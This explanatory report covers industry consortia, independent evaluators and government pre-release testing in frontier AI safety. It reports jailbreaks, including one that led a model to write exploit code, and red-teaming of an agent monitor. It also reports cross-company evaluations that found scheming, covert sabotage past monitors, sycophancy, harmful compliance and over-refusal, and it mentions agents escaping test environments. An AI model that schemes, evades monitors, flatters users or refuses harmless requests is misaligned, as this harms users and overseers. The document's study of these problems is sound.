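# Industry consortia, independent expert advisers and early regulator engagement in AI safety

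## What are the three routes, and how could anyone tell whether they work?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They do part of their safety work with people they do not employ, through three routes. Competitors meet in an industry consortium, a standing body funded by its members. Outside experts advise a developer, test its models or review its safety claims. Public authorities talk with a developer or test its model before the model's public release. In late 2026 all three routes remain mostly voluntary, and supporters and critics disagree about how much safer they make AI.

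An episode in June 2026 involved both a rival and a government institute. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models and also sells access to Claude through its cloud business, found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

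The flaw does not seem to have passed directly from one company to the other. *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who took concerns about Anthropic's models to senior Trump administration officials. *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, in Financial Express, cites Politico's account that the government had asked Amazon for its view. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone until 1 July. Before access returned, the old and new safeguards were tested by researchers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing and standards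 body in the Commerce Department without regulatory powers. Anthropic reports that the researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving outside reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. That same month METR described a shorter exercise at OpenAI. A METR staff member and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and they found several new vulnerabilities.

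### Who pays, who chooses and who can refuse

| | Industry consortium | Outside experts | Early regulator engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The member companies | The developer, or the experts from their own funds | Taxpayers, with staff time and computing from the developer |
| Who chooses the participants | The consortium and its members | The developer | The developer offers a model; the government picks the testers |
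| Who can say no | Any member, about any finding | The developer, over access and advice; the expert, by walking away | Either side, until the government turns to some other legal power |

The main consortium is the Frontier Model Forum. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to Congress as an industry-supported nonprofit with six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and a policy against lobbying. Its members practise information sharing, the continuing and usually confidential exchange of safety-relevant findings, though no law requires them to. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies a designated authority that a specified kind of event has happened, usually because a law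 or an order requires it.

Outside experts serve as advisers, whose advice the company may decline, and as evaluators, who test models or review safety claims. The developer sets the terms for both. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, a kind of tie that a group of evaluators had opposed in an open letter. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

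Early regulator engagement covers informal briefings, regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of a new product under agreed conditions for a limited time) and pre-deployment testing (testing a model before its public release). CAISI does this testing in the United States, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. Neither can compel a developer to take part, but a government has other powers. Financial Express reports that in June 2026 officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. When that failed, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls.

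### From 2023 to the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure ways of sharing safety information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In 2024 the Forum took part in the AI Seoul Summit, started its first workstreams and completed an initial round of its research fund. Its members signed the information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The US and UK government institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names that year, though CyberScoop found that they continued to collaborate with the laboratories. The pace quickened after the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments at several companies. On 15 September OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic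 and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) likened to the self-regulator of US brokers. The three hope to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Later in September six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. On 18 November California's governor published recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory and widen incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). That month six governments and ten AI companies also backed a "Paris call" that promises some independent testing and early warnings. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. On 3 December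 the White House said that the companies in its accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### Why a developer would share

A company that tells a rival about a flaw gives away useful information. One reason to do it anyway is that the public and the authorities do not distinguish one laboratory's accidents from another's. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited an attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face when he called on the whole industry to slow down, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). California's proposals, which followed dozens of incidents, would set baseline standards for every AI company, including those that had no accidents.

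Another reason is that no company sees every threat. People who want to misuse a model can try several, and a technique that defeats one developer's safeguards may defeat another's. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes research by one of its authors that found tens to hundreds of "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two out of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. Companies share information most readily when doing so also protects their revenue. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the three companies have used the Forum to exchange signs that Chinese competitors are training cheap imitations on their models' outputs, a practice that US officials think costs American laboratories billions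 of dollars a year.

Sharing may also win trust. Anthropic says it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything, because some details would help attackers and others are commercially sensitive. An evaluator who sees the material and publishes a reasoned conclusion gives the public a partial substitute. Companies may also have a more self-interested motive, since a working voluntary scheme gives them an argument for delaying a compulsory one. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much this motive matters. Anthropic wrote in its Fable 5 post that strong regulation should codify the rules and apply them equally to all frontier developers. But regulation can also benefit incumbents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer-protection regulator, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions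 while lobbying for new rules, and he warned that people could see it as "moat digging".

### Why it might hold back

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum's members would gain from protection against all of these, so it has an interest in saying so, but critics of the companies describe much the same incentives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A company can avoid creating that record by not replying to people who report risks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. Fear of liability might explain this, but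 so might an overstretched safety team, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not claim to know which is right.

Trade secrets are a more obvious obstacle, since a useful description of a flaw can reveal how a company trains or protects its models. Competition is another, because a company that skips work on safeguards can release its models sooner and annoy fewer customers. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards, and the classifier it added after Amazon's finding flags harmless coding requests more often.

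Free-riding is another problem. Suppose that a company that documents a jailbreak it found loses 3 units in staff time and legal exposure, and saves each of five fellow members 2 units. The others gain 10 units in total, but the finder gains nothing because it has already fixed its own model. If every member reasons this way, none will share, though all would be better off if everyone did. Repeated dealing can solve the problem, because members may stop sharing with a company that never contributes, but only if they can see who contributes.

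The June episode probably sharpened these fears, since a report about one flaw took a flagship product off the market for nearly three weeks. The Forum advises designing sharing schemes so that taking part does not trigger a duty to report to a regulator. That would encourage candour among companies, but it could also mean that six competitors know about a serious flaw and no public authority does, unless separate rules require it to be reported.

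### Activity, conduct and outcomes

The evidence that a route "works" varies widely in strength and can be sorted into three levels. *Activity* means that people met, transferred money or shared documents. *Changed conduct* means that a developer did something it would not otherwise have done, such as fixing a flaw or delaying a release. *Changed outcomes* means less harm, such as fewer break-ins, fewer successful attacks or fewer people hurt.

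Most of what the companies publish about the Forum describes activity. The Frontier Model Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, but not how many, how often or which members sent them. The Forum's later issue brief also claims an effect on members' conduct, crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It names no improvement and no firm, so an outsider cannot check the claim.

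The Fable 5 case is much better evidence of changed conduct, because the flaw, the fix and the dates are public. The cause of the change is still uncertain. Anthropic regarded the behaviour as a borderline case that exposed no dangerous capability unique to its strongest models, and it might well have left the classifier alone had the government not intervened, so the export controls may have mattered more than Amazon's warning. Anthropic also found that all the other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. If so, blocking it in Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, and a visible, burdensome change in conduct left people not much safer.

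Outcomes are also hard to measure. Disclosed incidents may rise because more went wrong or because companies became more willing to report them, and a disaster that a shared warning prevented does not appear in the data.

### Careful firms join, and other ways to be misled

Comparing companies that use a route with companies that do not can mislead, because companies choose whether to use it. In a hypothetical industry of 20 developers, ten are careful and have 2 serious incidents a year each, and ten are careless and have 8 each. A safety group opens that has no effect on its members' incidents. Eight careful firms join because membership requires little that they were not already doing, and two careless firms join for the publicity.

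| | Incidents at careful firms | Incidents at careless firms | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 members | 8 × 2 = 16 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 3.2 |
| 10 non-members | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 6.8 |

Members have fewer than half as many incidents as non-members, and the group could truthfully advertise this. But careful firms have 2 incidents whether or not they are members, and careless firms have 8 either way. The whole gap exists because careful firms were more likely to join. Data on real companies doesn't label them as careful or careless, so it is easy to credit membership for the gap by mistake.

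Comparing two years can just as easily make an effective group look like a failure. Suppose now that the group prevents a quarter of its members' incidents in a year when more capable models double the underlying number everywhere. Members' incidents still rise from 3.2 to 4.8 each (3.2 × 2 × 0.75). The proper comparison is with the 6.4 incidents each member would have had without the group. Nobody can observe that figure, the counterfactual, but the non-members offer a way to estimate it. Their incidents doubled, from 6.8 to 13.6, so the members' probably would have doubled too, provided that both sets of firms faced the same trend.

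Researchers have even less to work with in frontier AI. All of the Forum's members signed the sharing agreement, and they include most of the leading American developers, so there are few similar companies left to compare them with. The Forum also publishes some of its guidance, which may help non-members and so hide a real effect. Selection can also work in reverse, when companies seek scrutiny because things have gone badly. Anthropic and OpenAI promised closer outside scrutiny in September 2026, after a run of accidents, but accidents often become less frequent after an unusually bad period whether or not anyone brings in a reviewer.

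Records of individual flaws would help more than company averages. If each member published when it received a warning and when it fixed the flaw, researchers could compare repair times for flaws that went through the channel with those for similar flaws that did not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked the companies to disclose how much they use the Forum's channel. They also want an independent clearinghouse to publish, for each model, how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix.

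## What do rival developers share through industry groups?

The Frontier Model Forum's four founders admitted Amazon and Meta in May 2024, according to its *Publications*. The membership had not changed when Meserole testified to Congress in June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are not members.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists the conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and independent research, take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for them for at least three years.

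The capability requirement for membership is fairly easy to meet. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* requires a frontier model, which it defines as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Models improve so quickly that several companies outside the Forum could probably qualify. The safety conditions mostly concern documents and procedures. A member needs a review process that could stop a release, even if it never has, and the published conditions include no penalty for a member that later fails to meet them.

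Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and a board of their representatives oversees its executive director. Four of the six board members named in its *Annual Report* (2025) held policy or public-affairs posts at their companies. Operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, when equal fees from the six member companies would have been $500,000 each. That is very little for companies of this size, and the total is enough to fund a small secretariat but not to run a laboratory.

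The Forum has three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. It publishes its work on best practices, and by the end of July 2026 it had released 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on subjects from biological risk to the security of AI agents.

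### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum relies mainly on the AI Safety Fund for research, which the fund supports outside the companies. The fund began in October 2023 with backing from the Forum's four founding members and several philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The annual report puts the fund at $12 million, while the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts it at "$10 million+". Since the two rounds total about $9.2 million, between roughly $1 million and $3 million may remain, before running costs. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent gaps.

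The nonprofit Meridian Institute ran the fund as an intermediary until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum has managed the money directly since then, which gives the developers a closer role in choosing who studies their products. There is little evidence so far that they use this to favour sympathetic researchers. The second round of grants included one to FAR.AI, a research organisation whose leader, Adam Gleave, later co-wrote the critique of jailbreak disclosure discussed above.

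The fund also gave a grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which used it to build the Virology Capabilities Test. The test's 322 questions, many with original photographs, measure how well a model can help someone whose virus experiment has gone wrong. The questions are available to regulators and academic researchers as well as to the member companies' safety teams. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but as of December 2025 it was holding them back for a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous.

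### The agreement of March 2025

Information sharing took longer to arrange. The Forum began with material that its members already published. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on how people were misusing its models, the Forum helped them notify researchers at the other companies. Meanwhile, the members' lawyers and technical experts spent about a year working out what companies could share privately and how to protect companies that did. All the members then signed the agreement, which covers three kinds of information.

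*Vulnerabilities* are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with training data to plant a fault in the model. *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A report of a threat might name a suspected attacker or describe the technical traces the attacker left. *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping to make chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human control.

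A capability report is probably the hardest for a company to send. If a company warns that its unreleased model has become much better at breaking into computers, rivals learn how good its next product will be, and perhaps when to expect it. A jailbreak report, by contrast, reveals a weakness in a product that rivals can already buy and test.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information only with each other, and they may use it for nine listed purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and fixing their own security gaps. All nine exclude commercial use. The Forum has built what it calls legal and technical infrastructure to keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with competition law. In its public accounts of its information-sharing agreement, the Forum mentions no audit of how recipients use the information and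 no penalty for misusing it, so confidentiality seems to depend on contract and on each member's wish to keep receiving reports.

### One flaw, two companies

Suppose two invented members, Alder and Birch, both sell chatbots that refuse to help with biological weapons. On 1 March a tester at Alder finds that a certain way of framing a request gets past the refusals. Alder fixes its model, then considers whether the flaw falls under the agreement. It does because it concerns a biological risk, whereas a trick that only made the chatbot swear would not. Alder's lawyers remove customers' data and anything that reveals how the company trains its models. On 5 March the safety team sends a description and some test prompts through the Forum.

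A researcher at Birch tries the prompts on Birch's chatbot, and 40 out of 100 attempts succeed. Birch's engineers generate artificial examples of the same trick and train the chatbot to resist them, a use the agreement allows. On 19 March they test it again with 100 new prompts, because it might have memorised the old ones. Three attempts succeed. The engineers also try harmless questions from biology students, and the chatbot now refuses 2% of them, up from 1%. Birch accepts this increase and releases the change.

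The warning could have failed at several points. Alder might have kept quiet to avoid creating a record of its own flaw. Birch might have thought the flaw less serious than Alder did, or been unwilling to turn away twice as many students. In its public accounts, the Forum mentions no duty to act on a report or to tell the sender what happened. A common measure of severity might settle some of the disagreements, and the Forum has drafted one that combines how much harm a jailbreak makes possible with how easily people could find and use it. Comments on the draft are open until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

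Only the two companies and the Forum would know about the exchange. But an outsider could judge it from a few numbers: one report, 14 days from receipt to repair, and a drop in the attack success rate from 40% to 3%.

### What the Forum has reported

The Frontier Model Forum's progress update of February 2026 contains no numbers of this kind and no fix that a reader could trace to a shared warning. None of its examples was a capability of concern. Companies may indeed be holding back the most revealing information, though such an example might also have been too sensitive to publish.

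The claim became stronger between February and May. In February the sharing was said to have "supported firms' efforts" to improve safety, while the May issue brief credited it with the concrete but unnamed improvements mentioned earlier. Progress during those three months may explain the change.

The most specific result in the update is a set of shared resources for handling dual-use prompts, questions that a student or a terrorist might ask in the same words. Members used the channel to develop guidance on how models should answer these questions and datasets for testing the answers. This benefit is believable because every company has to set limits on what its models will answer, and a company that sets them alone risks being careless or too strict to be useful. But the Forum has not shown that any member changed its limits.

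The update also set out plans to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum and to build channels to governments where needed. The Forum's 2023 founding mandate had already included governments and other interested parties. In May 2026, the Forum still described sharing among its six members as a first step.

### Why the Forum wants sharing kept apart from reporting

Besides information sharing and incident reporting, the May brief describes incident response. Alder's message of 5 March, sent voluntarily before anyone had come to harm, was information sharing. Suppose that on 10 March a criminal used the same trick on Birch's chatbot to plan an attack. As incident response, Birch's security staff would close the account, block the trick and work out what the criminal had learned, perhaps with help from outside investigators. If the law classed the event as a reportable incident,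 Birch would also have to notify the authorities within a fixed time, which is incident reporting.

The Forum's main argument for separating them, as noted earlier, is that companies would share less if sharing triggered a duty to report. It also argues that many useful warnings concern near misses and odd results that fall below any sensible threshold for a formal report. If a law required companies to report all of these, the authorities would be overwhelmed with trivial notices, and if its definitions were vague, companies would report the same sort of event differently. The Forum adds that short deadlines can force companies to report before they know the cause, and that authorities may lack the staff to act on the reports they receive.

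Most of this is reasonable, but it comes from a body whose members would have to do the reporting and would prefer narrow definitions and generous deadlines in any case. A law can also keep warnings between developers separate from mandatory reports without exempting anything from reporting. It can require Birch to report the criminal's use of its chatbot whether or not Alder sent a warning. Alder then has no reason to stay silent, because its warning doesn't affect Birch's duty to report.

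The harder case, raised earlier, is when members know of a grave flaw but no public authority does. There is no incident to report until an attacker uses the flaw. Two days after publishing the brief, the Frontier Model Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A regulator that wants to hear about such flaws will therefore need its own channel.

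### Copying as a safety problem

Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has confirmed it takes part in the exchange of warnings about Chinese copying, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The copying uses distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often do this with their own models too, for instance to make a version small enough to run on a phone.

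The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) makes the safety argument that a copy can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that the danger grows when the copier releases the new model openly, since anyone can then use it without safeguards. The argument is plausible because a chatbot trained on a rival's best answers about computer code will learn to write code, but it will learn to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer also chooses to teach it that.

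But the Forum's definition depends more on whether the owner permits distillation than on how dangerous it is. Distillation counts as authorised when a company does it internally or when an open model's licence allows it, even if the copy keeps no safeguards. The Forum could answer that covert copying spreads more risk because the best closed models have more dangerous abilities than the open ones. Still, a definition written only for public safety would probably have mentioned safeguards.

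It is unclear how much harm the copying does, commercially or otherwise. The three companies have not shown how far Chinese developers depend on it. They have limited what they tell each other because they are unsure what competition law allows. According to Just Security, the White House has promised in a memo to help companies coordinate against the copying.

This suggests that the Forum protects its members' security, which only partly overlaps with public safety. Copying is also an unusually easy subject for rivals to cooperate on. A company that reports a suspicious network of accounts admits no fault and helps to stop someone who is taking its customers too, but it gets neither advantage from reporting a flaw in its own safeguards. Quick cooperation against copiers is therefore poor evidence that members tell each other about their own failures.

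### Other consortia and what they produce

Several other groups bring AI companies together, but mostly to produce documents and tools that anyone can use. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and its members also include charities and academics. It publishes guidance on responsible practice, including a 2023 guide to releasing large models safely. The Coalition for Secure AI, founded in 2024, publishes technical guidance on protecting AI systems from attackers. In February 2024, NIST convened a consortium to help it develop guidelines and ways of testing AI, with more than 200 organisations at its launch, including the Frontier Model Forum. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another such group, a standards body that The Information calls the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

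MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds public tests for AI systems, works on the subject closest to the Forum's. Its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark measures how safely a model responds to ordinary prompts and then how safely it responds under attack. MLCommons calls the drop between the two the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models it tested did worse under attack.

A benchmark like this shows customers and regulators that a problem is widespread and gives developers a score to improve, but including a new and dangerous trick would reveal it to everyone. Developers can instead describe the trick in a private warning to the engineers who need to know about it, though nobody else can then check whether those engineers acted on the warning.

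### Candour and accountability

Critics of the Forum's channel can object that members face no sanction for failing to share or to act, that the public has no record of what is shared, and that other companies are excluded. The usual reply is that firms will be frank only in confidence, and aviation has run confidential reporting systems for much the same reason. One participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* guessed that a company's lawyers and press officers would more readily approve sending research to rival laboratories than publishing it, but also questioned how the Forum would enforce anything.

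The case against sanctions is fairly strong. If the Forum required each member to send, say, ten reports a year, it would probably receive ten from each, many of them worthless. Meserole asked Congress to favour meaningful signals over volume for a similar reason. A duty to respond to reports would be easier to defend. Members could promise to tell the sender within 30 days whether they had reproduced a flaw and what they had done about it. The exchange would stay private, and the sender would at least learn whether the warning had been useful.

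One justification for the members-only rule is that every extra recipient is another possible source of a leak. Suppose each company that receives a jailbreak has a 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is then about 5% with five recipients (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 17% with 19. But a company that isn't warned may leave the flaw unfixed for months, and attackers can switch to the weakest model. The Forum could reduce the risk by sending outsiders a description of the flaw and sharing the working prompts only with members.

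Outside researchers cannot post to the channel, so they must approach each developer in turn. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own deadlines and do not guarantee action. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a separate centre for sharing information about AI threats. Meserole argued instead for strengthening existing channels, because he thought trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. He may be right about speed, but the Forum runs one of those channels, and it currently excludes outside researchers, who find many of the flaws.

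Confidentiality is hardest to defend as a reason for publishing no record at all. It justifies withholding a working jailbreak and probably the sender's name, but not obviously the number of reports members exchanged in a year or how long a typical repair took. The Forum has already proposed a more flexible approach for tests of biological risk in a March 2025 brief, which sorted results into those fit for the public, those for trusted experts only and those that should stay private.

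The same sorting would work for shared warnings if the Forum took care not to reveal who sent them. It has only six members, so if it announced a single capability report in the spring, journalists might guess the sender from the next product launch. Publishing annual totals some months late would make that much harder. Outsiders could also see for the first time how often members use the channel and whether repairs are getting faster.

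## Can rival developers test one another and set common standards?

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Both companies published their findings on 27 August, whereas the warnings that members send through the Frontier Model Forum are not public. They published despite a dispute earlier that month, when Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

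### What the companies found in 2025

OpenAI (2025) tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared the results with those of four of its own models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). It checked whether each model followed its developer's instructions when a user challenged them, resisted jailbreaks, and avoided inventing facts or scheming, which means lying to the people in charge or secretly working against them.

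The Claude models followed instructions well. In one test the developer's instructions contained a secret password, and neither the Claude models nor o3 ever revealed it. To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. Claude seemed slightly weaker than o3 and o4-mini on this test, but OpenAI's researchers read many of the apparent failures and concluded that an automatic grader had caused most of the gap, often by marking a tactful refusal as a harmful answer.

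The models differed most clearly on factual questions. With web browsing switched off, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more but also made more up. Neither habit is plainly safer. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, one model might decline 70, get 12 right and get 18 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Both are right in 40% of the answers they give, but the second is more useful to someone who checks its answers and more dangerous to someone who doesn't. In one of the real tests, o3 and the Claude models did have about the same ratio of right to wrong answers.

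To test for scheming, OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times on each model. In one, an AI agent has to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that breaking the promise would produce a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, and OpenAI found almost no difference overall between its own models and Anthropic's.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. A version of Claude played difficult users in thousands of simulated conversations with the same four OpenAI models. Claude also scored the replies, usually without being told which model had written them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped most readily with harmful projects. When their instructions encouraged it, they gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs, often after a simple request. OpenAI's o3 did as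 well as Claude or better on most of the tests, but it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. All the models except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them too easily.

### Why the scores do not rank the companies

Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons. Anthropic ran most of its tests through software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of the conversations, almost certainly because the format was unfamiliar. In a test of sabotage, the Claude models were much better than OpenAI's at doing harmful work without a monitor noticing. Anthropic attributed most of that gap to its own set-up, which discarded the OpenAI models' private reasoning between turns, so the OpenAI models' lower scores are weak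 evidence that they were safer.

The way testers collect their questions can also distort results. Suppose that, of 1,000 possible tricks, 100 work on each of two models and 30 work on both. The first model's developer tests both models with the 100 tricks that work on its own. The first model fails all 100 and the second fails 30, so the second looks more than three times as safe, even though the two are equally weak. OpenAI built its test of conflicting instructions in roughly this way and expected Claude to do well on it. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, which tilted that test against Claude.

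The companies had also relaxed some of the filters around their models, so the results apply to the models, not to the products customers used. Both companies have since replaced those models, so the scores are now of historical interest.

### What changed, and the attempt at a second round

Neither company has traced a specific fix to the other's findings. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5, including less sycophancy and better resistance to misuse, but it credited its own training methods and launched the model in early August 2025, only weeks after the testing. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI's four areas for testing Anthropic's models did not include sycophancy, so the progress on sycophancy in Opus 4.1 probably had little to do with the exchange.

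The more believable benefit is better tests. Bowman and colleagues write that they learned from the work many ways to improve Anthropic's evaluations, and OpenAI valued seeing its models in situations it had not thought to test. This is a modest change in conduct, and outsiders cannot easily check it. Bowman and colleagues also expected joint work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and each developer knows its rival's models less well than its own. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would spread the benefit more efficiently.

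The two companies do not seem to have repeated the exercise. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that they had discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercially available models and not keep each other's data. News outlets disagreed about what happened next. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described continuing negotiations, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had fallen through after reaching the contracts stage. Even if the companies reach a deal, tests of models already on sale come too late to stop a dangerous release. The tests also would not cover the experimental agents inside a laboratory, which caused some of the worst trouble in 2026.

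### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

Rival developers test each other's models only when both agree. A standing body could test every developer's models the same way before release. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July 2026, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers.

According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, Hassabis wanted the US government to back the body and AI companies to fund it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. It would test whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or deceive their users. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to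 work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The rule would cover foreign and openly released models but exempt start-ups and academic systems. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI supported the plan within a day, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point.

Industry funding makes sense because testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power. It also gives the companies leverage over the tester, which is presumably why Hassabis wanted an independent majority on the board. He did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

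The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, states that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. According to the same summary, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

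By late September the three companies had a list of jobs for their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would spell out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require in practice. It would also certify auditors, so that a company could not present a review by a friendly firm as an independent audit.

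The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had enough resources, and the group had not settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Few people know the subject better, but METR already evaluates Anthropic and might want the authority's certificate, so Barnes would need to stay out of any decision about METR. 李 adds that the group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

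### What gives FINRA its force

Almost every firm that trades securities for the American public must belong to FINRA. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, examines its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

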